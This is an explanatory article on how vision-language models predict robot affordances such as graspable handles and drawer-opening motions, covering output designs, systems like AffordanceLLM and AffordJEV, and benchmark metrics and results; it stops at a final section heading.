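# Affordance prediction for robots: can vision-language models identify graspable, pushable and openable parts?

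## What must a robot know about an object besides its name?

Affordance prediction is the task of working out, from camera images and sometimes other sensors, which actions an object makes possible for a particular agent, and where and how the agent should carry them out. In robotics, it comes between recognition and movement. Recognition software can label a region of an image "drawer", but to open the drawer with a gripper, the robot must also determine which part to hold, how to angle the fingers, whether to pull or push, and which way the drawer will move. Roboticists now use vision-language models (VLMs) for many of these questions. VLMs take images and text as input and output text, which sometimes includes image coordinates.

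### Gibson's concept

The word "affordance" comes from psychology. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book, James J. Gibson defined an environment's affordances as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes", including both benefits and dangers. Many of his examples depend on the size and weight of the animal's body. A surface affords standing on if it is nearly level, nearly flat, and large and rigid enough for that animal. A seat should be about knee-high, so a child needs a lower seat than an adult. His rule for grasping also applies to robots. The object must have opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, and a large object needs a handle.

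An affordance in this sense relates an agent's abilities to its surroundings. Gibson wrote that it "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer". Theorists still argue over whether it is a property of the object that appears only with the right agent, or a relation between the object and the agent. The practical consequence for a robot is the same on either view.

A robot with one arm and a gripper that opens to 10 cm cannot grasp a sealed cardboard box that is 40 cm on each side and weighs 6 kg, though it can push the box along the floor. A robot with two strong arms can lift the same box by pressing on opposite sides. Whether the box is "liftable" therefore depends on the robot and cannot be determined by examining the box alone, which is why some tests of VLMs vary the robot as well as the object.

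Gibson also argued that an affordance does not depend on the observer's needs. A drawer affords opening even while the robot's job is to wipe its front, so a robot needs an instruction as well as a list of what an object affords. He further insisted that perceiving an affordance is different from classifying an object. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and someone can see what it is good for whatever they call it. The converse is more worrying for robotics, since a model may name a piece of furniture perfectly without correctly predicting how it opens.

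Roboticists have since made the relation more explicit. *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents* (2021), a review, describes a 2007 formalism by Montesano and colleagues that relates objects, actions and effects. It also describes a 2016 formalism by Cruz and colleagues that adds the agent's current state, because the same action on the same object can have different effects in different situations. For example, an arm already holding a mug cannot pull a handle. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), another review, describes affordances in robotics more simply as the actions that are possible given the robot's embodiment and the cues in the scene.

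### Parts and joints

Gibson's remark about handles explains why so much of this field concerns parts. The front of a kitchen drawer is too wide for most grippers, but the bar screwed to it is narrow enough. The bar is the drawer's actionable part, meaning the part that an agent acts on. Buttons and lids are also actionable parts. Objects with parts that move on joints, such as drawers, cupboards and ovens, are called articulated objects.

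Most furniture moves on two kinds of joint. A hinge, or revolute joint, lets a part turn about an axis, and a slide, or prismatic joint, lets it move along a line. *Building a movable robot model*, a tutorial for the widely used robot software framework ROS, specifies a slide's limits in metres and a hinge's in radians.

The type of joint determines the path a gripper must follow. A drawer handle moves straight out, while a cupboard handle moves along an arc whose radius is its distance from the hinge. If the handle is 40 cm from the hinge and the door opens by 60 degrees, the handle ends up about 35 cm further out and 20 cm to the side. A gripper pulling in a straight line would strain against the hinge for most of the way. *Opening Cabinets and Drawers in the Real World* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built around this difference. The robot estimates where each object's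 handle is and which way the surface faces. For hinged cabinets, it must also estimate the hinge's axis and the radius of the arc.

### Opening one drawer

Suppose a robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper has to open a kitchen drawer fitted with a horizontal bar handle. The job has six steps, and the robot can succeed at one and still fail at the next.

The robot starts by recognising the drawer, but the detector that Gupta and colleagues used missed some cabinets altogether. They attributed this partly to the detector being trained on images of luxury homes and then used in offices and ordinary apartments. The robot also has to pick out the right drawer among several. In *VIA*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose AI agents with no robot-specific training drive a robot arm by positioning a virtual gripper on a screen. One task was to open the middle drawer of three, and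 one agent's failures came from opening the wrong one, even though it had correctly recognised it as a drawer.

Once the right drawer is in view, the robot selects the handle. Gupta and colleagues show a case in which their detector mistook keyholes for handles, so checking the selection is a sensible precaution. In the interface that Hu and colleagues built, the agent proposes a pixel, the software draws a crosshair there, and the agent checks whether the crosshair lies on the middle drawer's handle. Checking by sight helps less when the drawer is transparent, because the handle is hard to locate precisely. In that case, the robot in *FORCA* (2026) touches the handle to refine its estimate.

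The robot must also know which action to take, and locating the handle precisely doesn't settle that. People open and close a drawer by the same handle, so the robot needs to know that the drawer is already shut to rule out pushing. A person could also hang a tea towel on the handle. Knowing that the object is a drawer isn't always enough either, because some drawers have no handle and open when a person presses on the front.

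Once the robot has correctly chosen to pull, it needs a grasp pose, which is the gripper's full position and orientation when the fingers close. On a horizontal bar, the fingers should close from above and below. If the wrist is turned 90 degrees, they close along the length of the bar, with nothing between them to hold. Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem with vertical handles. Their robot approached from the side, the open gripper bumped into the handle, and the fingers closed without the handle between them. They also had trouble with depth. Their gripper gets shorter as it closes, so small errors in calibration or in where the robot had parked were enough to make it miss. They eventually had the robot move forward until it touched something, in one-centimetre steps for drawers.

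Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM4Robot-Bench* that a secure grasp is no use if it blocks the operation it is meant for. In their example, a robot hanging a hat on a rack must hold the hat while keeping its opening clear.

The robot must also know how a part's joint moves, because its hand has to follow that motion. In one real-world failure, *ArticuBot* (2025), a system for opening articulated objects, predicted that a dishwasher would open downwards, as many bottom-hinged models do. This one slid out horizontally, so the arm pushed in the wrong direction until the force on it grew excessive and it had to stop.

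A robot that pulls in the right direction can still fail if its grip can't transmit enough force. A gripper that pinches the bar from above and below pulls by friction alone. If each finger presses with force N and the coefficient of friction is μ, the maximum pull is 2μN. A grip of 20 newtons per finger and a coefficient of 0.4 therefore gives 16 newtons, and the fingers will slip off the bar if a heavily loaded drawer needs 25. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-IKEA*, contrast this with how people open a stubborn drawer, by hooking a finger behind the bar. The finger then pulls directly against the metal, and friction no longer limits the force. Yu and colleagues add that the pull must overcome the friction in the drawer's guide without dragging the whole cabinet along.

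Some errors matter less than others. Gupta and colleagues deliberately gave their robot the wrong radius for one hinged cabinet, by as much as 10 cm, after making sure it had a firm grasp, and the door still opened a fair way. A poor grasp was a much bigger problem, because most of the cabinets sprang shut when the gripper let go partway.

The last step is checking, and half of it should happen before the arm moves. The robot needs to know whether the bar is thinner than the gripper's widest opening, whether a finger fits between the bar and the drawer front, and whether the arm can reach the handle. The Stretch RE2 robot that Gupta and colleagues used could not operate handles higher than 1.2 m because its lift does not go that far. Even if a model described such a handle correctly, the robot would be unable to open the cupboard.

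It is harder to tell whether a drawer is locked. *Affordances in Robotic Tasks* (2020), a survey, repeats William Gaver's classification of affordances as perceptible, hidden or false. A perceptible affordance is one that the agent has the information to notice and act on, a hidden affordance exists but is not evident, and a false affordance is one that the agent perceives but that has no real function, such as a placebo button. A locked drawer has a false affordance of opening until someone turns the key, and in a photograph it may look exactly like an unlocked one. The robot finds out by pulling gently and then checking a new image to see whether the drawer moved. It needs the new image because, as Yu and colleagues note of their own set-up, the control software reports only that a commanded movement finished.

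### A word, a place and a motion

A model can help with this job by giving a word, a place or a motion. The word might be "pullable". The place might be the pixel at the middle of the bar, or a mask, which is the set of pixels that belong to the handle. The motion might be a grasp pose together with a direction of travel. The literature uses "affordance" for all three. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* lists systems whose affordance output is a point, a box, a mask or a gripper pose. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025), a survey, has separate headings for affordances that draw on part names and object categories, on 2D images, and on 3D shape and joints.

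Acting on an object takes more information than naming it or pointing to it. A word is a choice from a short list. A pixel takes two numbers, or three if a depth camera converts it to a point in space. A grasp pose takes six, three for position and three for orientation, and the path after contact requires still more. Even a perfect pixel therefore doesn't determine the wrist angle or the direction of the pull. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AFUN*, describe a system that predicts both a mask for where to interact and a 3D curve for how the object should move after contact. They argue that most earlier work on locating affordances finds the region but doesn't specify the motion. The mask and curve still don't specify how the fingers should close, but a separate grasping program can work that out from the mask.

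Naming the right action is the weakest evidence that a model knows where and how to perform it. Nearly every drawer opens by pulling, so a model could answer "pullable" from general knowledge even if the image were blank. Locating the right part is better evidence that the model has used the image, but the handle may be the only thing that stands out on a plain white drawer front, so a model could pick it out without knowing what it is for. A correct location also doesn't determine the motion, since the handle of that sliding dishwasher would have been at the same pixel if the door had been hinged.

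A robot can open a drawer without having worked out for itself where the handle is or that it should be pulled. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and output robot movements, may never put the affordance into words. Xu and colleagues trained a control program in simulation that learned to thread a finger through the loop of a handle before pulling, but the simulator supplied the handle's exact coordinates, so the program never had to find a handle in an image.

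A robot's success in opening a drawer is also weak evidence that any single prediction it made was correct. In a real-world demonstration in *OpenHEART* (2026), a legged robot with an arm grasped a drawer handle with its gripper misaligned, and the grasp was unstable. The robot grasped the handle again within about a second and then opened the drawer.

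## How does a vision-language model predict an affordance?

A vision-language model outputs text, but a robot needs a location in the image. The main designs differ in how they get from text to a location.

The model's image encoder turns the picture into a few hundred vectors. A language model processes those vectors together with the words of the instruction and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes the hidden state, a long list of numbers that determines which token it chooses. Most designs use only the finished text, but one feeds the hidden state to a program that draws masks.

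| Design | Output of the language model | What turns it into a region | Usual training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates as text | Digits for a point or box | A segmentation program, if the robot needs a mask | The correct digits, or a reward for accuracy |
| Numbered marks | The number of a marked region | The region that carries the number | None beyond the model's general training |
| Mask token | A special token and its hidden state | A mask decoder | The correct mask, pixel by pixel, and the correct text |
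| Chain | The name of a part | A separate detector or segmenter | None beyond the general training of each model |

### Coordinates as text

A model might locate a drawer handle by writing the pixel coordinates of the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box. One of the two systems in *Egocentric Instruction-oriented Affordance Prediction via Large Multimodal Model* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2025) works this way. Without further training for the task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B receives an image and an instruction and writes a box. SAM, a general-purpose segmentation program, then converts the box into a mask.

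Models learn to write coordinates as they learn to write other text, through training that raises the probability of the correct next token. The usual training loss compares tokens without measuring the distance between coordinates. If the true value is 412, then 413 and 512 each contain one wrong digit, although 512 is off by a hundred pixels. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by rewarding the model for how well the finished box fits.

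RealVLG-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning to write both boxes and grasps as text. In *UniRAP*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own model, also called UniRAP, on unfamiliar objects. They scored boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, on a scale of 0 to 100. One version of RealVLG-R1 scored 84.6 for its boxes, but only 18.9% of its grasps were accurate, even though a grasp could be off by almost 30 degrees and still count as accurate. UniRAP, which computes grasps without writing them as text, scored only 68.4 for its boxes, but 63.3% of its grasps were accurate. Writing numbers as text seems to work well enough for boxes but poorly for grasp angles.

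An error specific to models that write coordinates as text is to describe a handle correctly and then give a point on the bare wall beside it. This can happen because nothing ties the numbers to the edges of a real object. Boxes have a further problem, because a box around a diagonal handle contains mostly door, and the segmentation program may return the door instead of the handle.

### Numbered marks

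A model that chooses among marked regions can't miss in that way. In this method, called Set-of-Mark prompting, a segmentation program first divides the image into regions, colours them and prints a number on each. The model then receives the marked image with the instruction and answers with one or more numbers. Ji and colleagues used this method with GPT-4o for their second system.

The model can only choose from the regions it is given, so if the program has merged a white handle with the white door behind it, no number is correct. The marks also cover some of the image, which matters most when the object part is small. *AffordJEV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training two versions of a model that judges candidate regions. One version used numbers painted on the image, and the other used features computed from the pixels of each region. The painted numbers lowered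 the average IoU from 71.4 to 67.8 on the benchmark that supplied the training data, and from 70.7 to 63.1 on UMD, a set of images of hand tools.

Whether marks work better than coordinates is less clear. On the 14,861 images that Ji and colleagues collected, Qwen2.5-VL with coordinates scored 0.519 on a measure of heatmap similarity that runs from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o with marks scored 0.355. On the 1,704 images from ordinary homes and other uncontrolled settings, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.273 and GPT-4o scored 0.282. The two systems used different models, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the output format.

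### A token that becomes a mask

LISA, a general segmentation model, established the technique of adding a special token to the language model's vocabulary and decoding that token's hidden state into a mask. *AffordanceLLM* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the technique to affordances.

Their system takes an image and a question made from a template, which asks what part of a named object someone should interact with to perform a named action. It also estimates a depth map from the photograph and encodes it alongside the image. The language model, from LLaVA-7B, writes a short sentence containing the special token. A small network projects that token's hidden state into a query vector q, and a decoder combines q with the image features F to produce the affordance map:

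M = Decoder(F, q)

Training uses a weighted sum of two losses, L = L_aff + 0.01 × L_text. The affordance loss compares the predicted map with a human annotation at each pixel, and the text loss measures error in the sentence. A handle covers so little of a photograph that an almost blank map could achieve a low loss if every pixel counted equally, so Qian and colleagues weighted pixels inside the true region at 0.95 and those outside it at 0.05. Because the decoder and language model train together, an error in the map also adjusts the language model.

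AffordanceLLM was trained on 868 annotated images and tested on 807 images of other kinds of objects, most of which had no close counterpart in the training set. It scored 0.361 for heatmap similarity, compared with 0.282 for LOCATE, an earlier system without a language model. On an easier split, where the test objects resembled the training objects, the two systems scored about the same.

Qian and colleagues attribute the advantage to the language model's general knowledge, but one of their own checks suggests that the question contributed less than one might expect. In a version without depth, they replaced the whole question with "Hi", and the score fell from 0.352 to 0.325, still above LOCATE's. Most of the performance must therefore have come from the picture, presumably because many objects have one obvious place to act. Replacing the image encoder with a lower-resolution one lowered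 the score more, to 0.286.

A mask decoder can colour any set of pixels, including half of one object and half of another, and the accompanying sentence may not reveal the error. AffordanceLLM sometimes marked the wrong object when several were present. It also marked a knife's handle for "cut with", where the annotators had marked the blade. The question is arguably at fault there, since a person holds the handle to cut with the blade.

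### RAGNet and its grasping system

AffordanceLLM was trained on about a thousand images, too few to cover much of the range of objects in a home. *RAGNet* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combines 273,000 images of 180 kinds of objects from five existing collections, including robot recordings, photographs taken from a person's viewpoint and simulated scenes.

The labels are masks that mark where to grasp. The mask covers only the handle of an object that has one, such as a wok, but the whole of a drinks can, a pen or a computer mouse. Wu and colleagues reused existing masks where they could and otherwise used segmentation programs, including one that recognises parts such as knife handles. People drew the masks that the programs could not produce reliably, including those for drawers, doors, wardrobes and microwave ovens in the photographs taken from a person's viewpoint.

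The instructions come in three forms:

- A template asks for the affordance map of a named object.
- An "easy" reasoning instruction names the object in an ordinary request, such as "Can you find a mug for tea?"
- A "hard" one gives only the purpose, such as "I need something to drink coffee."

GPT-4 wrote roughly 26,000 reasoning instructions and matching replies based on the objects' names. When an object's state mattered, Wu and colleagues added a keyword, such as "open" for a closed microwave.

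The grasping system AffordanceNet has two stages. The first adapts LISA by putting the sentence "You are an embodied robot" before each instruction and adding a second special token reserved for affordances. The language model writes a reply containing the tokens, and SAM's decoder turns their hidden state into a mask.

The second stage converts the mask into a grasp. For each masked pixel (u, v), a depth camera supplies the distance d, and the system calculates the point's position in space:

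(x, y, z, 1) = T · K⁻¹ · (u·d, v·d, d, 1)

K describes the camera's optics, and T converts positions from the camera's frame of reference to the robot's. The result is a cloud of 3D points on the handle alone. GraspNet, an existing grasp planner, then proposes a gripper pose for those points.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on a real arm with ten objects and ten attempts at each. It succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 32% for GraspNet without the mask. GraspNet can't follow instructions, so they tested it with only the target object on the table.

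Only some of that gain can come from choosing the right part. Success with the hammer rose from 20% to 80%, plausibly because the mask marked the handle. But success also rose from 40% to 80% with the can and from 10% to 60% with the pen, and RAGNet's labels cover those objects whole. For these, the mask probably helped by separating the object from the table.

Indirect instructions had little effect on mask accuracy but a larger effect on the robot's success rate. On a set of photographs of tools and kitchenware, the average IoU was 58.3 with easy instructions and 58.2 with hard ones. In tests with five of the objects, the robot arm succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts with the template, 31 with easy instructions and 24 with hard ones. The samples are small, but they suggest that wording may matter even when the mask score barely changes.

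The training data also had a large effect. Wu and colleagues added the collections one at a time and tested the model each time on tabletop images of objects it had not seen in training. Adding other images from the same tabletop collection raised the average IoU from 8.0 to 51.5. Training on that kind of scene therefore mattered at least as much as training on affordances.

### Naming the part and finding it separately

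In a chain, a language model names the part and a separate detector or segmenter searches the image for it. The two models need no joint training. Wang and colleagues tested a chain in which Qwen3-VL-8B writes a short phrase and SAM 3, a segmentation model that accepts phrases, finds the matching region. This chain averaged an IoU of 42.5 across eight test sets. Their own model, AFUN, scored 69.3, but it had trained on data from the same four benchmarks, so the gap overstates the advantage of its design.

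AffordanceNet averaged 45.0 on those eight sets, barely ahead of the untrained chain. It led by 59.6 to 40.3 on the tool photographs that resembled its training data, but trailed by 29.0 to 41.4 on InstructPart, a benchmark of everyday objects and their parts. A chain can draw on the broad training of both its models, while a decoder may do well mainly on images like those it trained on.

The error specific to the chain is naming the correct part and then locating the wrong region. Wu and colleagues in effect tested for this by giving three detectors the correct name, such as "hammer handle", and using SAM 2 to refine the detectors' boxes into masks. The average IoU was between 34.7 and 40.9, so the detectors made errors even with the correct name. When VLPart, one of the three, supplied the masks for the robot arm, the arm succeeded in 17 of 50 attempts and never picked up the wok.

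In return, the chain is easy to inspect, because an engineer can read the phrase, look at the region and see which was wrong. The engineer can then replace the model that produced it without retraining the other.

### "Open the cupboard" in two designs

Suppose a robot's camera shows a kitchen unit with two hinged doors and a drawer below them, all with the same steel bar handles. The left door is already open, and the instruction is "open the cupboard".

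In the chain, Qwen3-VL receives the image and the instruction and writes "cupboard door handle". SAM 3 receives the image and that phrase, but not the instruction. It may return both door handles, and perhaps the drawer's bar as well, since all three look alike. The system then needs a rule for choosing one, such as taking the most confident match. If it chooses the drawer's bar, the robot will pull out the drawer even though Qwen3-VL named the right part. A more specific phrase, such as "handle of the closed door on the right", would resolve the ambiguity only if SAM 3 could interpret it.

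In a decoder system such as AffordanceNet, the language model processes the same image and instruction and writes a reply containing the special token. The token's hidden state depends on the whole instruction and scene, so one door already being open can influence the mask even if no text mentions it. The decoder then draws the mask, ideally over the right-hand bar. If the mask covers parts of both door handles instead, the reply may still sensibly describe holding the handle. The engineer has no intermediate phrase to check and would probably have to collect more training examples of two-door cupboards.

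Both systems pass the masked points to a grasp planner without specifying which side the hinge is on. The instruction "close the cupboard" could produce the same mask.

### Proposing a region, then checking it

In all four designs, the robot can end up acting on a bad first answer. Ji and colleagues noticed that models seemed better at judging a marked region than at producing one, and used this difference to build a method they call "search against verifiers".

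The method uses one model in two roles. The Actor proposes a contact region, as coordinates or as a choice of numbered marks. Software draws the region on the image, and the Verifier checks whether it suits the instruction. If it doesn't, the Verifier describes the part the robot should touch, including its appearance and its position relative to other objects. The Actor uses this feedback to propose another region. The loop stops when the Verifier approves or the number of rounds reaches a limit, and the Verifier then selects the best of the proposals. A second loop chooses the direction of motion from 26 options, which combine forward or backward, up or down, and left or right along one, two or three axes.

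The loop modestly improved the predicted regions. Heatmap similarity rose from 0.519 to 0.530 for Qwen2.5-VL with coordinates, and from 0.355 to 0.391 for GPT-4o with marks. In simulated manipulation of ten kinds of objects, the loop raised the success rate or left it unchanged in every case.

The directions remained poor. Ji and colleagues scored them by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. Over the whole dataset, the loop raised GPT-4o's average from 0.040 to 0.060. That is close to what random guessing would give, though they call the results acceptable because the averages are positive. GPT-4o did better on the 1,704 images from uncontrolled settings, averaging 0.235.

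Using the same model to propose a region and check it can also make an error seem more reliable than it would without the check. If the model mistakes a keyhole for a handle when it proposes a region, it may well make the same mistake when it checks, and approve the region.

AffordJEV also checks candidate regions, but it uses a judge trained for this task and produces no written reasoning. It receives an image, the name of an object and an operation, such as "cupboard" and "open". SAM 3 finds the object, and a second program divides it into at most six parts, plus any pieces left over. The judge estimates the probability that each part is the one that performs the operation, and the system keeps the parts that score above 0.5.

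The system then divides every part again. If the judge accepted a region containing a handle and a strip of door, the system can remove the strip. If the judge rejected every part, the system can still find a smaller piece, such as a handle that the first division had merged with the door. When the system is uncertain about the object and finds no convincing part on it, it tries other candidate objects.

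Li, Zhang and colleagues built the training set by running the same segmentation programs on 1,230 photographs, so it contains the same kind of ragged fragments that the judge model receives in use. The model learned to estimate how much of each fragment lies inside the correct part and whether the fragment belongs in the best-fitting combination, and a fragment must pass both tests.

On InstructPart, AffordJEV's average IoU was 71.4, against 61.7 for the best competing method, which reasons in text before choosing a region. Most of the benefit came from starting with the object and then choosing among its parts. When the judge had to choose among the parts of everything in the image at once, the score fell to 43.7, and the system accepted no region for 319 of the 835 questions. Without going back and refining, the score fell less, to 66.4.

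In the examples that Li, Zhang and colleagues show, rival systems often marked the most prominent region, such as an oven's window when the action was "open". They chose those examples by hand from cases in which AffordJEV did well, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common the error is.

AffordJEV still depends on the quality of its candidate regions. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculated that accepting exactly the candidates that lie mostly inside the correct part would score 78.8 on InstructPart. Better selection could therefore raise the score by about seven points, but most of the remaining error comes from the candidates themselves. The system is also given the object's name, so it does not need to infer that "somewhere to put the plates" means the cupboard.

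### Training for the motion and the grasp

AFUN and UniRAP, both from 2026, extend the decoder design to predict more than a mask. AFUN adds the 3D motion curve described earlier, which Wang and colleagues obtained without retraining a large model.

In one system, Qwen3-VL, SAM 3 and a 3D encoder were left unchanged, and only the connections between them and a motion decoder were trained, about 32 million parameters in all. The connections begin with 64 learned tokens appended to the instruction. Half of these tokens carry information to SAM 3 and half to the motion decoder.

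Training has three stages because untrained tokens would give SAM 3 meaningless input, and the resulting poor masks would disrupt the motion decoder's training. The first stage trains the tokens to reproduce the effect of SAM 3's own text input, using ordinary image captions. The second trains them to produce affordance masks, using four existing datasets. The third adds the motion decoder, once the masks are reliable.

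The motion is a Bézier curve, which a short list of control points determines:

B(t) = Σₖ C(K, k) · (1 − t)^(K−k) · t^k · Pₖ, for t from 0 to 1

P₀ is the centre of the masked region in space, C(K, k) is the binomial coefficient, and the decoder predicts the other K points. Depending on those points, the same formula can describe a drawer's straight path or a cupboard door's arc.

Examples of motion are scarce, so Wang and colleagues extracted them from recordings of people and robots handling objects. A vision-language model named the moving part, SAM 3 tracked it, and depth data turned the track into a 3D path. Here the chain design produced the labels, so its mistakes could have entered the training data. Automatic filtering reduced 1.24 million recorded actions to about 223,000 examples, and manual checking left just under 60,000.

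The predicted curves are still rough, with end points an average of 44 cm from the true ones on 721 examples from scans of real rooms. Even so, the system opened a drawer and a microwave with a real robot arm in 80% of attempts. It failed on a spray bottle and a car's sun visor, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the lack of anything similar in the training data.

UniRAP uses extra decoding to compute a mask, a box and a set of candidate grasps from the hidden state of one special token. Each grasp has a centre, an angle and a width in the image. UniRAP represents the angle θ by cos 2θ and sin 2θ, because a two-fingered gripper turned by 180 degrees makes the same grasp. Unlike grasps written as digits, the candidates are tied to the object because they start from 32 points spread across its mask.

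Li, Hu and colleagues had many masks to train on but few grasps paired with instructions. They trained the model first on general segmentation, then on affordance masks. In the third stage, they used grasping datasets without instructions and marked the target with a point or a box. Only the fourth stage used grasps paired with language. Leaving out the third stage reduced grasp accuracy on unfamiliar objects from 63.3% to 26.4%, so the grasps without instructions contributed much of the final performance.

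Li, Hu and colleagues then compared three ways of grasping 13 household objects with a real robot arm, making ten attempts per object with each method. GraspNet succeeded in 43.8% of attempts with AffordanceNet's masks and 55.4% with UniRAP's masks. UniRAP's own grasps succeeded in 88.5%. Better masks therefore raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points, and replacing GraspNet with UniRAP's own grasps raised it by another 33. The researchers explain that GraspNet struggles when depth readings are unreliable, as they often are on small or shiny objects.

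All 13 objects were loose, so the test didn't involve a handle fixed to a door. For "open the cupboard", UniRAP would supply a grasp but no path for the door. AFUN would supply the path but need a separate planner for the grasp.

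## How well do models point to the place to grasp or pull?

Most of these designs produce a point, a box, a mask or a heatmap on the image, which researchers compare with a region that people have marked as correct. The same output can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

### Measuring a location

For masks and boxes, the usual measure is IoU. If P is the set of predicted pixels and G is the set of correct ones, then

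IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

Suppose a mug covers 4,000 pixels of an image, its handle covers 400 of them, and a model is asked where to hold the mug. If the model marks the whole mug, the overlap with the handle is 400 pixels and the combined area is 4,000, so the IoU is 0.10. If it marks only 40 pixels in the middle of the handle, the overlap is 40 pixels and the combined area is 400, so the IoU is also 0.10. A robot could aim directly at the 40-pixel patch, but the whole-mug mask would let a grasp planner choose a point anywhere on the mug.

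Models that output points need a different measure. The hit rate is the share of predicted points that land in the correct region:

hit rate = (predicted points inside G) / (all predicted points)

Some tests also count a point as a hit if it lies within a set distance of the true point. A point in the middle of a handle counts as a hit, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell where the handle ends.

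A heatmap gives every pixel a share of the total, so that all the shares add up to 1. Two common measures compare a predicted heatmap P with a true one G. Histogram similarity (SIM) adds up the overlap, and Kullback-Leibler divergence (KLD) penalises a prediction for giving too little weight to places that matter in the true heatmap:

SIM = Σᵢ min(Pᵢ, Gᵢ)

KLD = Σᵢ Gᵢ · ln(Gᵢ / Pᵢ)

A perfect prediction has a SIM of 1 and a KLD of 0. For a four-cell image with a true heatmap of (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) and a prediction of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), SIM is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 + 0 = 0.70. Cells where the true value is zero add nothing to KLD, so it is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.31.

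A prediction that puts everything in the first cell, (1, 0, 0, 0), also has a SIM of 0.70, but its KLD is infinite because it gives no weight to the second cell. In practice, software adds a tiny constant, which makes the KLD very large instead of infinite. Yet a robot that aims for the cell with the highest value would go to exactly the right place. Heatmap measures score how well a model reproduces the whole pattern, but a robot may need only one good spot.

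### Where people touch objects

Qian and colleagues reported AffordanceLLM's heatmap similarity of 0.361 as a SIM score on AGD20K, a widely used image collection that Luo and colleagues introduced in 2022. The collection contains 26,100 images, according to Hao, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *RoboAfford++*. Most show people using objects, and the rest show objects alone. To make the test heatmaps, annotators looked at how people use objects, such as where they hold a cup or sit on a chair, and marked the same places on a picture of the object alone. Software then blurred the marks.

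These regions reflect human hands, which creates problems for a two-finger gripper. A person may lift a mug by putting fingers through the handle, but a gripper's fingers may be too thick for the loop. The gripper could pinch the rim instead, but a heatmap of human contact might give the rim no weight. A person can also hold a bottle around its widest part when the gripper can only fit around the neck.

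Some correct regions in AGD20K, such as the knife's blade for "cut with", aren't places to hold. A high SIM on AGD20K is therefore good evidence that a model can identify which part of an object matters for an action, but weaker evidence that a gripper should go there.

### Finding an object and finding its part

*Point-It-Out* (September 2025) is a benchmark with three stages of increasing difficulty. In the first, the question names what the model should locate, such as "The handle of the second-level drawer". In the second, task-driven pointing, the question gives a purpose and the model must work out the place, as in "Where should I push to close the drawer?" or "Where should I press to flush the toilet?" In the third, the model draws a path across the image that a robot's gripper could follow.

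The first two stages have 501 questions about 241 images of homes, kitchens, roads and robots at work, and people drew the correct masks by hand. The third stage has about 100 questions. It has no answer key because a gripper can reach the same goal by many paths, so people and a language model rated the paths from 1 to 5.

The researchers tested 14 models, some of which output boxes and others points. Earlier work had compared the two by scattering points evenly over each box and counting hits. That is unfair to boxes, which can't follow the shape of an irregular or diagonal part. *Point-It-Out* instead divides a box's IoU by the IoU of the tightest box that encloses the correct mask:

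s = IoU(predicted box, mask) / IoU(tightest box, mask)

If a diagonal handle fills 30% of its tightest box, that box has an IoU of 0.30 but a score of 1. The formula requires a box, and the paper doesn't explain how it applies to a point, so small differences in score between models that output points and models that output boxes may not be meaningful.

In the first stage, every model did clearly worse at locating parts of objects than on the other questions. Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, an open model trained to point, were among the best overall, but both scored below 0.5 on parts. On the affordance questions in the second stage, Molmo scored highest, but still below 0.4. But not all of those questions are about handles and buttons. Some are about where to put a fork down after dinner, and in one the model has to switch into the left-turn lane.

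Models did better when asked to recommend an object, as in "My hand is wet. What can I use to dry it?" General knowledge is enough to choose a towel, and the towel is usually a large target.

RoboAfford-Eval, the benchmark that Hao and colleagues published in November 2025, also separates questions about objects from questions about parts. Of its 338 questions, 114 are about finding an object from a description, 124 are about finding the part to use, and 100 are about finding free space. Each question's score is the share of the model's points that land in any correct mask, and the table gives average scores as percentages.

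| Model | Finding the object | Finding the part | Finding free space |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 15.9 | 25.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.4 | 13.1 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.4 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.0 | 14.5 | 41.8 |
| Molmo (7B) | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 19.5 | 8.3 | 21.9 |
| RoboPoint (13B) | 55.7 | 35.0 | 44.2 |
| RoboAfford-Qwen++ (7B) | 70.5 | 63.1 | 55.8 |

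All of these models did worse on parts than on objects, except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did about equally badly on both.

Molmo's result on RoboAfford-Eval is suspicious because almost none of its points were correct, yet it scored highest on the affordance questions in *Point-It-Out*. RoboAfford-Eval expects coordinates in pixels and penalises points outside the image, whereas Molmo normally gives coordinates as percentages of the image's width and height. If those percentages were read as pixels, nearly every point would be in the wrong place even if Molmo had found the right part. The other general models also use various coordinate conventions, so their scores may partly reflect the format of their answers.

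Models that point well in general don't necessarily point well at parts. *Pointing-VLA* (August 2026) compares models on two sets of questions, one about target points for a robot's task and one about functional parts. FSD, a model built for robot manipulation, put 61.8% of its points in the right region on the first set but 9.6% on the second. Embodied-R1, another robotics model, dropped from 63.7% to 40.9%. GPT-4o scored about 10% on both.

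### What training on locations adds

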